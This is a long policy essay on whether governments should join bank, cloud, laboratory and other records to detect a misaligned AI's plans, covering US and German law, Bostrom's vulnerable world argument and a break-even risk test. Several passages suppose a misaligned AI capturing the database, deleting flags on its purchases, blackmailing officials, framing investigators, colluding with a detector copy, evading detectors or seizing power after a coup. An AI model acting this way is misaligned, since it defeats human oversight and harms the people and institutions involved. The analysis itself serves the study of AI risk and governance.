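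Some evidence supports a weaker claim, that automation reduces the number of people involved in surveillance. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial-recognition AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. But the departments still needed people to analyse the results. The Xinjiang platform deals with reluctant officials differently, by scoring them on how well they complete their tasks and letting supervisors track them. So a surveillance system can weaken officials' power to refuse well before it can replace the officials themselves.

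Automation might also give AI developers the power to refuse. If a government rents its AI from a company, the company can forbid some uses, as Anthropic tried to do in its dispute with the US Department of War. Developers could also train models to refuse unlawful orders. But a government could then switch to a more compliant supplier or build its own model. Forethought expects supervision to be weakest during a crisis. A credible warning about a misaligned AI would create such a crisis, and could lead a legislature to approve both the surveillance and the automation in a hurry.

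### If an AI or an intruder takes over the system

A joined database would be valuable to the kind of AI it was meant to catch. A misaligned AI that controlled the database could see which of its own purchases had been flagged and delete the flags. It could also find officials vulnerable to blackmail, or raise false suspicions about the investigators closest to discovering it.

An AI could get that control by breaking in, and OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 that current systems can take over an internal service and read hundreds of stored secrets. It might also be part of the surveillance system from the start, because searching so many records would require AI. If the government used the same model that many companies used for office work, the detector and the agent it was looking for could be copies of that model with the same hidden aim. Nobody has reported such a case, but the detector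 would be hard to check because its operators could not read all the records themselves.

Human intruders have already captured a surveillance system. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) describes how unknown attackers tapped about 100 mobile phones on the Vodafone network in Greece in 2004 and 2005, including the prime minister's. The attackers secretly switched on a function in the network's equipment that was meant for lawful police wiretaps. Vodafone had not bought the software that managed and recorded those wiretaps, so the usual audit trail was missing. The attackers remained undetected for months. A joined database would give an intruder far more than phone calls, all in one place.

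A leader who captured the system might also lose it to his own AI. Forethought points out that someone could stage a coup with AI that only appeared loyal. He might hold power for a time before the AI took it from him. The surveillance system would then have helped to cause an AI takeover, which it was built to prevent.

Operators could reduce these risks by using models from several developers to check one another, and by keeping logs that no model can alter. They could also require two people to approve any search for a named person. These measures would make the system harder to capture, but an AI that could deceive or blackmail one of the approvers could still gain access. Keeping the records apart limits the damage more reliably, because an intruder who breaks into a bank's systems would get only that bank's records.

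### Why surveillance does not guarantee tyranny

Many governments can watch their citizens closely and remain democratic. Tax authorities know what people earn, and the NSA held records of most Americans' calls for over a decade without any president using them to stay in office. East Germany's government collapsed in 1989 despite having one of the most intensive surveillance systems in history. The Stasi knew a great deal about the protesters, but knowing who they were did not help the government work out how to satisfy them.

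East Germany's collapse also depended on the restraint of its security forces. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the forces assembled there did not attack them. If Forethought is right about loyal AI, a future government might not face such restraint. The past failures of surveillance states are therefore reassuring about joined data used by human police, but much less so if the police are automated.

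Institutions have also reversed abuses, and the same technology is much more dangerous where they are weak. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records, and Germany's constitutional court restricted searches like the one for sleeper agents. After the Church committee's investigation, the Justice Department issued rules for the FBI's domestic investigations, and in 1978 Congress required warrants for national-security wiretaps. In Xinjiang, many of the platform's practices appear to break Chinese law, but Human Rights Watch observes that nobody can hold the government to that law because China lacks independent courts and a free press.

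However, the American reversals were slow, and they began with people who broke the rules. COINTELPRO ran for 15 years and ended in April 1971, a month after burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent copies to newspapers. The telephone records programme became public because Snowden leaked it. A system that recorded every search and every employee's contacts would help prevent abuse by junior staff, but it would also help senior officials identify the next person who talked to a journalist.

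Elections also offer uncertain protection. Voters can remove a government that misuses the data, but they can also elect one that intends to misuse it, and that government would inherit a working system. A safeguard that depends on the current government's good character could therefore fail without a coup.

Forethought makes the best argument that monitoring could prevent a seizure of power. Building a secret army today requires so many people that somebody would almost certainly notice or talk. If AI did the design and robots did the manufacturing, there might be no such witnesses, and the remaining evidence could be purchases of chips, materials and factory equipment. Joined commercial records might then expose the plot.

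Most of Forethought's recommendations are narrower than that. It recommends that AI companies log how people use their most powerful systems, especially executives and officials with privileged access, and look for misuse that becomes visible only over many sessions. It also proposes that AI systems alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. This monitoring covers a small number of people who could plausibly seize a country, and it doesn't require access to the general public's bank statements.

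Joining data to detect a plot also works only if the results reach someone the plotters do not control. Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely plotters, and it wants the information to go to auditors, company employees and legislators from all the major parties. If the executive alone ran a joined database, a president planning a coup could use it to find out who was preparing to stop him.

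## How much data is already being joined, and what limits it?

By December 2026, American agencies had merged some of their largest collections of personal records, and they could buy or demand many others. But they did not routinely receive records of everyone's bank payments, cloud rentals and laboratory orders, which private companies hold. The law slows the joining of data but leaves large gaps, partly because American rules mostly govern how officials obtain data rather than how they analyse it afterwards.

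### Records the government already holds

On 20 March 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14243* (2025) against "information silos", meaning records that one agency keeps from others. Its stated purpose is to reduce duplication and make overpayments and fraud easier to detect. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), agency heads must give federal officials full access to unclassified records for this purpose and let agencies share and consolidate them. Agency heads must also get access to data from every state programme that receives federal money, including data in third-party databases.

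The government's argument is reasonable but limited. Someone who claims the same benefit in two states looks honest to each state, and the fraud shows only when their records are compared. The same reasoning supports joining records to find a dispersed plan. POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, replies that the order isn't really about efficiency, and that consolidation goes against good data security and helps the administration deport people at the expense of privacy.

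The best-documented merger came from a separate order on elections, which Trump signed five days later. Since 1986, officials had used a system called SAVE to check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for public benefits. In May 2025 the Department of Homeland Security connected it to Social Security records, which cover people born in the United States, and let state officials check many voters at once. A state uploads names with dates of birth or Social Security numbers, the Social Security Administration looks for matches, and SAVE returns either a confirmation of citizenship or a request for more information.

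In June 2026 a federal judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, ruled the expanded SAVE system unlawful in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). Sooknanan found that the agencies had launched it without the public notice that privacy law requires, that they knew it broke that law, and that they knew some of their citizenship data was unreliable. States had already cancelled the voter registrations of some citizens whom SAVE wrongly identified as noncitizens.

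The U.S. Supreme Court let the system resume on 25 September, with three justices dissenting. The majority in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) reasoned that a 1996 immigration law probably overrides the privacy laws, because it stops officials from restricting the exchange of citizenship information with Homeland Security. The order is temporary, and the courts could still rule against the system. But the order shows how a government can justify a new join with a law that Congress passed almost 30 years earlier for another purpose. That law covers only citizenship and immigration status, so it would not authorise a search for AI plans.

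Homeland Security has also built a broader collection. *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms* (Reichmann) describes a "data lake" at its citizenship agency that includes millions of Americans' Social Security numbers, along with tax, employment, medical and biometric records. The watchdog group CREW, which supports a class action against the project, alleges that the data lake also includes state voter registrations (*Lawsuit challenges Trump administration’s illegal national citizenship database*). Judges have stopped some transfers. In February 2026, Judge Indira Talwani blocked the tax and Social Security agencies from sharing taxpayer data with immigration authorities.

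These collections would help an investigator find out who owns a company or whether a contractor is a real person, but they would reveal little about what an AI agent had bought.

### Records for sale

Agencies can also buy personal data from data brokers without a warrant. This data is called commercially available information, and much of it comes from phone apps and online advertising. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it bought phone location data and did not believe it needed a warrant. A 2022 report to the Director of National Intelligence, declassified in 2023, acknowledged that such data could reveal sensitive details about nearly everyone, and that agencies could once get such details only by targeting particular people.

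Defenders of these purchases point out that advertisers and foreign governments can buy the same data, so a ban would put only American agencies at a disadvantage. Critics answer that advertisers cannot arrest anyone, and that officials should not be able to buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop most such purchases, but the Senate did not vote on it.

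Purchased phone data would probably be less useful against an AI than against a protest movement. An AI agent doesn't carry a phone, although a contractor working for it probably does. Commercial databases of company ownership and shipping might help more, and they intrude much less on private life.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anyone who collects this much data needs software to read it, and the supplier may try to restrict how that software is used. In early 2026, Anthropic would not let the Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission for every lawful use. Its officials said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which they described as already illegal, and that a contractor should not decide how the military does its job.

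In the statement described earlier, Amodei answered that the law had fallen behind the technology, because agencies may lawfully buy the scattered personal data that he feared AI would combine. A promise to obey the law would still let agencies buy and combine this data, so the two sides had a substantive disagreement even if the department was sincere.

In late February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related declaration under a different law while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

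In May the department announced agreements with several other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks for lawful purposes. OpenAI had said in March that its contract ruled out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. Such a restriction could matter, but outsiders cannot check how a company enforces it on a classified network. The government lost one supplier when Anthropic refused, but had agreements with several others within about ten weeks.

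### Section 702 after its lapse

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law used to discover Najibullah Zazi's email, requires American communications and cloud companies to hand over the messages of foreign targets. When a target writes to an American, the American's side of the exchange also goes into the government's database, and the FBI can search for it by the American's name without a warrant.

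Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continued. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection rests on certifications that a special court approves for a year at a time. The court approved the latest ones in March, and they remain valid despite the lapse. They run until 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

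The lapse was partly an accident of politics. As Locke Step recounts in the opinion newsletter *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, the House rejected even a three-week extension by 218 votes to 198. Democrats opposed it because they wanted Trump to withdraw his acting Director of National Intelligence, while 19 Republicans voted no because the bill did not require warrants. The vote therefore doesn't show that the House rejected the programme itself.

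Both parties are divided over what to do next. The House passed a longer renewal in April, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up. In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA asked Congress to act by 9 December. Supporters want to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Opponents say this would deny Congress a separate vote on warrants. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) notes that the new Democratic majority would probably reform the law if Congress waited until January. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal in the defence bill.

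The government argues that the FBI needs no second permission to search messages that agencies have collected lawfully. The House bill would instead tighten internal checks by requiring approval from FBI lawyers and monthly reviews, and by setting criminal penalties for knowing violations. Critics reply that internal checks have failed before. Locke Step cites a 2022 surveillance court opinion documenting more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. Some of those searches involved people arrested during the George Floyd protests, and one batch covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

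The urgency is hard to judge. Jay Clayton, who is Director of National Intelligence and leads the administration's Super Intelligence Force, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He worried that companies might start refusing requests, though they are still legally obliged to comply. That obligation will be much harder to defend after 17 March unless Congress acts.

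### Local votes against Flock cameras

In November 2026 some voters had a direct say on one form of joined data. Flock Safety sells cameras that record the number plates of passing cars, and police can search sightings from other places as well as their own area. The Post Millennial's *Midterm voters reject Flock surveillance cameras amid privacy concerns* quotes a letter from Senator Josh Hawley saying that the company claims to have more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states and to make over 20 billion vehicle scans a month.

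League City, a suburb of Houston, asked residents whether its police should keep using 55 of these cameras. They voted no, 25,436 to 21,673, in unofficial results (Percival, 2026, *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras*). The vote was advisory, but the council had promised to follow it, and the mayor asked staff to cover the cameras the next day. York, a small town in Maine, banned plate readers on the same day. Voters in Pflugerville, Texas, required their council to adopt rules on surveillance technology.

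League City's police argued that the cameras helped with 305 investigations in a year, including murders and robberies (PJ Media's *Texas Voters Rejected Flock Plate Readers, but the Mayor Wanted Them Covered* (2026)). "Helped" could mean anything from a minor lead to an arrest. Voters rejected the cameras even though the police could offer local cases as evidence, which nobody proposing a search for AI plans could do.

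Residents of Conroe, Texas, will vote on 1 May 2027 on whether to ban plate readers that systematically track drivers who are not under investigation. The proposal would also limit data joining by stopping the city from keeping routine access to vehicle databases that cover several jurisdictions (FOX 26 Houston's *Conroe voters to decide fate of Flock license plate cameras*). In Arizona, a Republican state senator has proposed requiring approval from 60% of a town's voters before the town can install plate readers (KJZZ's *Proposed Arizona bill would introduce sweeping regulation of automatic license plate readers* (2026)).

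A few local votes are weak evidence of national opinion, especially since places where people already object are the most likely to hold them. The votes also had little effect on Flock's network, since League City had fewer than one in 2,000 of its cameras. But opposition came from conservative as well as liberal places, and people could organise because the cameras, unlike a federal data lake, were in plain view.

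### American limits on joining records

Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974 after proposals in the 1960s for a national data centre caused a public outcry. The act forbids federal agencies from sharing a person's records with each other without that person's consent, unless an exception applies. The broadest exception is for a "routine use", which must be compatible with the agency's original purpose in collecting the records. An agency that wants to use records in a new way must normally publish a notice and give the public 30 days to comment.

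A second law, from 1988, covers computer matching, in which agencies compare lists to find people who appear on more than one. It requires a written agreement before matching begins, and it states that nothing in it authorises a national data bank. But the law applies mainly to checks on benefits and government payrolls. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Data Integration and Individual Rights* lists matching for research and statistics among the law's exclusions. The law also excludes evidence-gathering against named people under investigation, and matches for foreign counterintelligence. A search for AI plans would probably fall outside the law, because it would not be a check on benefits or payrolls.

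Another gap in the Privacy Act is that it protects citizens and permanent residents but not companies. The small company in the four-supplier example could not use the act to stop agencies from sharing its records, although its director and the contractor might be able to protect their own.

The Constitution's Fourth Amendment restricts searches of companies as well as people. But the Supreme Court has long held that customers lose most of this protection for records they give to a business. It applied this rule to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979.

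The U.S. Supreme Court made an exception for phone location in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which held that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of location records from a phone company. In June 2026, the Court extended that holding to two hours of location data from Google in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant for information on every phone within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the crime. Google first provided locations without names. The police narrowed the list, and Google then identified three users, including Okello Chatrie.

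Six justices agreed that this was a search. The majority treated location data differently from bank records because it reveals far more about a person and because people, who can hardly live without a phone, do not really choose to share it. The Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

*Chatrie* is the closest American precedent to a search for an unknown AI plan, because the police began with everybody's records and looked for a pattern. The majority also rejected the argument that a small extract is harmless. The Court reasoned that a two-hour limit does little to restrain officials if they can pick any two hours from an "all-encompassing database". A lawyer could use the same reasoning against a joined system that returned only a few names from everyone's payments, rentals and orders.

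But the Court kept the older rule for bank records, and its decision concerned data that police had demanded from a company, not data they had bought. Joined bank, cloud and laboratory records might reveal as much as a phone's location does, even if each set is unprotected on its own. Judges could extend *Carpenter* to cover the combination but have not clearly done so.

### Germany's rule on analysing stored data

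On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police use automated analysis on the data they stored. Hesse was already using software from the American company Palantir to do this. The court held that such analysis intrudes on people's rights separately from the original collection, because linking old records can produce new knowledge about someone.

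The justification the police need depends on the data and the method. A simple search of a few files intrudes only slightly, but an open-ended search through many kinds of records intrudes severely, especially if the software learns its own patterns. For severe intrusions, the court required sufficiently specific signs of danger to something as important as a person's life. It struck down Hamburg's law and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own, with restrictions in the meantime.

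The ruling did not ban data fusion, and German police forces still use analysis software. But it closed, in Germany, the loophole that American agencies rely on when they say they may freely search whatever data they lawfully hold. Some American judges have moved in the same direction. In 2019 a federal appeals court treated an FBI search of Section 702 data as a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, and a judge in Brooklyn later ruled that warrantless searches for one resident's messages had been unconstitutional.

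### Where a search for AI plans would fall

No court appears to have considered a search for AI plans, so the table below is an inference from the general rules.

| Records | How American agencies could get them now | Main obstacle to searching everyone's |
|---|---|---|
| Tax, benefit and identity records | Sharing between agencies | Privacy Act and tax secrecy; the silo order's stated purpose is fraud and waste |
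| Bank payments | Legal demands to banks; banks' reports of suspicious activity | No general power to copy every account |
| Cloud records and messages to a contractor | Legal demands, normally with a warrant for what messages say | Communications privacy law; the Fourth Amendment |
| Laboratory orders | Legal demands, voluntary reports or purchase | Few specific privacy rules, but no general power to collect them all |
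| Phone locations | Purchase from brokers | *Chatrie*, if courts extend it to purchases |
| Foreigners' communications | Section 702, until 17 March 2027 | Agencies must choose each target, who must be a foreigner abroad |

The first and fifth rows describe data that agencies already share or buy. A government could probably combine this data for a new purpose by publishing notices and defending itself in court, as the US government did with SAVE. The other rows contain the records most likely to reveal an AI's purchases, and collecting those for the whole population would probably need a new law. Now that the NSA's bulk telephone programme has ended, agencies could not easily claim that an old surveillance law allows such collection.

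Section 702 doesn't clearly cover an escaped AI, because the law is written for foreign people and organisations and an AI agent is neither. If the agent rented a server through a foreign company, an agency might target that company, but it could not use Section 702 to target an American business the agent worked inside, like the one in the example.

A warrant for everyone's records would also be hard to obtain. Police in *Chatrie* could give a judge a crime, a place and a time. An agency looking for a plan that might not exist would have none of these, and German police would similarly struggle to show a specific danger.

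Investigators would not need a joined database or a new law to follow up a lead, such as a warning from an AI company about one customer's agent. They could use ordinary warrants and other legal demands to get records from that customer's bank and from the suppliers the customer had paid. American law also lets communications companies hand over records voluntarily if they believe in good faith that someone's life is in danger.

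## Does the risk of catastrophe justify watching everyone?

German judges would want signs of a specific danger before police searched everyone's records. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that a future technology might make mass murder so easy, and leave so little time to react, that a state could prevent it only by already watching everyone.

Bostrom's argument supports very extensive surveillance, but he had human attackers in mind. Watching the whole population is a poor way to find a misaligned AI. Anyone who accepts the argument also has to weigh it against the chance that the surveillance leads to lasting tyranny.

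### The vulnerable world argument

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

In his main example, a nuclear bomb could have been made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. If the easy method had worked, scientists could not have kept it secret for long, and no government could have confiscated every battery and window pane. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people today.

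The general argument has five steps:

1. If technological development continues, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless political conditions change.
2. Three conditions create the danger. States cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, they cannot reliably cooperate with one another, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
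3. People could respond by restricting technology, changing motives, policing individuals before they act, or strengthening global governance.
4. Restricting technology and changing motives cannot provide enough protection.
5. General protection therefore requires extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He calls the first step an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

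He supports the fourth step by pointing out that halting all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Governments could still slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but that would mostly delay the danger. He suggests that halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because one person would be enough to cause a catastrophe with some technologies. Restricting access to materials works if they are scarce, but not if they are as common as glass and batteries.

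Policing also does little about dangers from governments. If two states would each gain by striking first, watching their citizens does not remove that incentive, and Bostrom thinks it could make such conflicts worse.

### A camera around every neck

Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" to illustrate the most intensive policing. Everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI interprets the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch police. He calculates that the system could cover the world at $140 per person per year, which is less than 1% of world economic output.

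Bostrom expects that if a few great cities were destroyed, there would be strong public support for imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The three-flag rule in the earlier example would meet that standard if its errors were independent (30 innocent customers per plan), but not if they were correlated (3,000).

He concludes that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives one reason for more surveillance, but that other reasons might outweigh it. He does not say that anyone should build the panopticon. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. He also advises starting with partial measures, such as stricter customer checks in the biotechnology supply chain.

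Bostrom's most distinctive argument is that a government could build a surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused. A reliable system would take many years to build, but a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. He concedes that such a system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to activate it. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve before it can operate. He adds that building it carefully in calm times might prevent a more dangerous project begun in a panic.

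Joined records would be harder to keep in reserve than cameras. A camera switched on today can show today's preparations, but an analyst can't connect today's laboratory order to computing done last week without records from that week. Banks and suppliers already keep many of these records for their own purposes, so a government could prepare a fast legal route to them without holding a central copy. This would be much less dangerous than the form of readiness Bostrom describes.

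### Is there a right to privacy to override?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu deny that people have a moral right to privacy, a position they first argued in their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*. The book's core thesis, according to Sotala's *Book review* (2012), is that human morality evolved for cooperation in small groups and is poorly suited to threats such as weapons of mass destruction and climate change.

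Persson and Savulescu define a right to privacy as a right that others not acquire certain true information about you. They argue that rights can restrict only what people do, and that acquiring information is something that happens to a person, since anyone with open eyes learns what is in front of him. They also note that an all-knowing and morally perfect God would know everything about everyone without wronging anybody. The wrong can lie in how someone gets information, such as by breaking into a house, or in how he uses it, such as for blackmail. If they are correct, a government trying to prevent mass harm would not have to override a right to privacy, but it would still have to get and use information in acceptable ways.

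Jan Christoph Bublitz and Björn Lundgren objected by describing someone who stares at a person lying naked and helpless in the street. Persson and Savulescu agree that staring is probably wrong, but say this is because it exploits the person's misfortune, not because of the information gained. *The ethical application of biometric facial recognition technology* defends a broader view of privacy as a right to exclude others from observing you or having information about you. On that view, a government can wrong people by holding their records even if it never uses them.

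Even if Persson and Savulescu are right, their argument gives little support to joining everyone's records. To learn what is in a bank's files, a government has to demand, copy and search them, and these actions can violate rights. In their reply to Bublitz, *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, they also accept that legal rights to privacy can serve the common good. They compare following someone around to owning a weapon. Neither is necessarily wrong in itself, but the state may restrict both because of what people might do next. The same reasoning could justify a law against a joined database that a future government might misuse.

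### Lasting tyranny as a catastrophe

The economist Bryan Caplan (2008) treats totalitarianism as a global catastrophe in its own right. He guesses there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about 0.005% a year. He warns that people who want a world government to deal with other catastrophic risks could make this greater one more likely.

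The main totalitarian regimes of the past did not last very long, as Caplan (2005) observes, which offers some comfort. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume fairly normal lives after Mao. But people in those countries could compare their lives with life elsewhere. Bostrom similarly argues that a world government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better system.

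AI could also help a tyranny last longer, especially if it replaced the officials rulers depend on. According to *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025), machine learning already lets governments monitor citizens in much finer detail and intervene before they act. Caplan's estimate predates these systems, and he admitted it involved guesswork.

### Bostrom's critics

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom says the strength of his reason for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, so Hanson's doubt weakens the argument without refuting it.

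In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as a lottery. Engineers build new technologies from existing ones, so researchers could map how inventions depend on one another, identify the dangerous ones and avoid developing them. A good map would reduce the need for surveillance, but it might also help an attacker find those inventions.

Ćirković also argues that totalitarianism creates some of the people who want to destroy civilisation. His example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. Oppressive surveillance could plausibly drive some people to violence, though a novel is not evidence of how often this happens. It would not radicalise an AI in the same way, but it might make people more willing to help one.

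Surveillance could also prevent moral progress. Schneier (2018) argues in *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* that the campaigns against slavery and for women's rights began with ideas that were dangerous to express. Gay relationships also went from illegal to accepted only gradually, and perfect enforcement of the old laws might have stopped that change. A defender of Bostrom can reply that his argument supports suppressing only acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, such as destroying a city, but officials could still use the system for other purposes.

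Some of the criticism misstates Bostrom's position. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, described his plan as a universal antidote. A commenter replied that Bostrom had discussed the dangers himself, and the post's author conceded that the wording was sloppy.

### When the threat is an AI

Bostrom's panopticon monitors people's bodies. It monitors computers only through cameras that can capture what people type and what appears on their screens. An AI agent needs neither a keyboard nor a screen. In the four-supplier example, the company director's tag might show him asleep while the agent ordered laboratory work. The contractor's tag would show someone running ordinary errands.

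Bostrom's reason for giving up on changing motives is also weaker for AI. Nobody can adjust the motives of eight billion people, but copies of one AI model start with similar tendencies. A developer that discovered a dangerous aim could retrain or withdraw every copy it controlled. This would not help with an escaped copy, and developers may fail to notice the aim. Even so, testing a few widely used models could remove some of the danger without watching anyone.

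Monitoring AI companies' logs and the sellers of essential supplies is therefore better than monitoring the general population. An agent that ran on private hardware and bought nothing unusual could go undetected, but it would also be hard to find in the whole population's records.

AI developers themselves are another danger. Bostrom notes that a company leading a race to superintelligence might launch an unsafe system for fear of losing to a less careful rival. Governments already know who the leading developers are, and searching the public's bank records would not make those companies more careful.

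An AI could attempt several plans at once through its copies, and the threat of punishment might not deter it. Both differences favour more surveillance because they make it more important to intercept plans early, but they do not make the general population a better place to look.

### A break-even test

A simple comparison can show what someone has to believe to support data fusion. It is worth its risk only if:

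*r × p > q × s*

Here *p* is the yearly chance of the catastrophe, and *r* is the share of that chance that fusion removes beyond what the alternatives would remove. *q* is how much fusion adds to the yearly chance of a lasting tyranny, and *s* is how bad that tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe.

Suppose *p* is 0.1%, *r* is 20% and *s* is 0.5. Fusion then lowers the annual chance of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points. Dividing that by *s* gives a break-even *q* of 0.04%, or one in 2,500 a year. If fusion adds more risk of tyranny than that, it fails the test. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

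| Change to the example | Highest acceptable added chance of tyranny per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.04% |
| Catastrophe is ten times as likely (*p* = 1%) | 0.4% |
| Catastrophe is a tenth as likely (*p* = 0.01%) | 0.004% |
| Fusion removes little that the alternatives miss (*r* = 2%) | 0.004% |
| Tyranny is twice as bad as the catastrophe (*s* = 2) | 0.01% |
| Fusion's everyday harms add up to 0.01% of a catastrophe a year | 0.02% |

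A tenfold error in *p*, *r* or *s* changes the answer tenfold, so the most uncertain inputs matter most. Estimates of *p* could easily differ by a factor of 100. *The Weakness of the Strong*, a history of how democracies have responded to terrorism, finds that they have often exaggerated the threat. This is a reason to be suspicious of a high *p* from the agency asking for new powers. But an AI catastrophe would have no close precedent, so past exaggeration does not show that *p* is low.

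There is more evidence about *r*. Suppose guarding supplies and monitoring AI companies would stop 70% of catastrophic plans, and fusion looks for the other 30%. Before the AI adapts, fusion under the three-flag rule would catch 73% of those, making *r* about 22%. The illustrative 20% is therefore already optimistic, because reaching it also requires officials to act on every detection in time. If the AI adapted to all three detectors, the rule would catch only 2.7% of the remaining plans. *r* would fall to about 0.8%, and the break-even *q* to about 0.0016%.

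Caplan's guess gives a rough idea of what these thresholds mean. At 0.04%, fusion could make a lasting tyranny about nine times as likely as he guessed and still break even. After the AI adapts, fusion would fail the test if it raised the probability to about a third above his guess. The comparison is loose, because Caplan was considering a thousand-year world government. A shorter tyranny, or one confined to a single country, would be more likely but less bad.

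The value of *s* depends on the catastrophe. A thousand years of tyranny might well be worse than an attack that killed 15% of humanity, in which case *s* would be above 1. Many people would think extinction worse than tyranny, but extinction is also less likely, so a smaller *s* should come with a smaller *p*.

*q* could even be negative if fusion exposed someone's plan for a coup or, as Bostrom suggests, prevented a worse surveillance project. But a misaligned AI might capture and use the system, which would reduce *r*.

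### Waiting and turning back

The basic test assumes that a government could dismantle fusion once the danger passed. *Solutions to Big Data Privacy and Security Challenges*, a study of COVID-19 surveillance, observes that surveillance technologies tend to become permanent once introduced. Suppose the AI danger lasts 10 years but the database lasts 50. Fusion then prevents a 0.2% chance of catastrophe in total but adds a risk of tyranny for all 50 years, so the break-even *q* falls from 0.04% to 0.008% a year.

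Waiting for better evidence can be worthwhile when a decision is hard to reverse. Suppose officials think *r* is equally likely to be 20% or 2%, with *q* at 0.02% and the other inputs unchanged. If *r* is 20%, fusion gives a net benefit each year equal to preventing a 0.01% chance of catastrophe. If *r* is 2%, it gives a net loss of 0.008% each year. Building the system immediately and keeping it for 30 years has an expected benefit of 0.03%. If the officials instead spent two years finding out which value was right, and built the system only if *r* was 20%, the expected benefit would be 0.14%.

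The main objection to waiting is Bostrom's point about timing. The calculation spreads the danger evenly over 30 years, but the danger might be concentrated in the first two. Tests in a simulated economy might also mislead the officials. Waiting is more sensible if a government uses the time to guard supplies and prepare legal access to records, because those measures would help whatever the test results.

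### Objections to deciding by sums

A system that barely passes the test may still be unacceptable. *‘Personal Health Surveillance’*, which discusses monitoring people's health habits, argues that surveillance of a whole population must be proportionate even if a majority supports it. It treats the requirement that benefits at least equal harms as a weak one. If a government required the benefits to be ten times the expected harm, the highest acceptable *q* in the original example would be 0.004%, slightly less than Caplan's estimate of the total yearly risk.

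The sum also leaves out how harms are distributed. Everyone would benefit from preventing a catastrophe, but false suspicion might fall mostly on a few people, as it did on Muslim students in Germany. *The Group Right to Mutual Privacy* adds that privacy protects the space in which people develop dissent and activism, so all citizens share an interest in it. Adding up what each person would pay to keep their bank records private would miss that shared interest.

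Persson and Savulescu, who are sceptical of moral rights, also distinguish what would be right in an extreme case from what the law should require. They suggest that a person might have a duty to accept a terrible death if it were the only way to save a million people from the same fate, but they do not want a law requiring this, because the situation is so unlikely to arise. Someone could similarly accept total surveillance in an imaginable emergency but oppose a permanent law that allows it.

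*Democratising Risk* recommends that researchers state the moral and factual assumptions in their risk estimates and open their judgements to democratic influence. A legislature considering data fusion could ask for a range for each input to the risk estimate and hear from people who dispute those ranges. The agency that would run the system should not choose the numbers alone.

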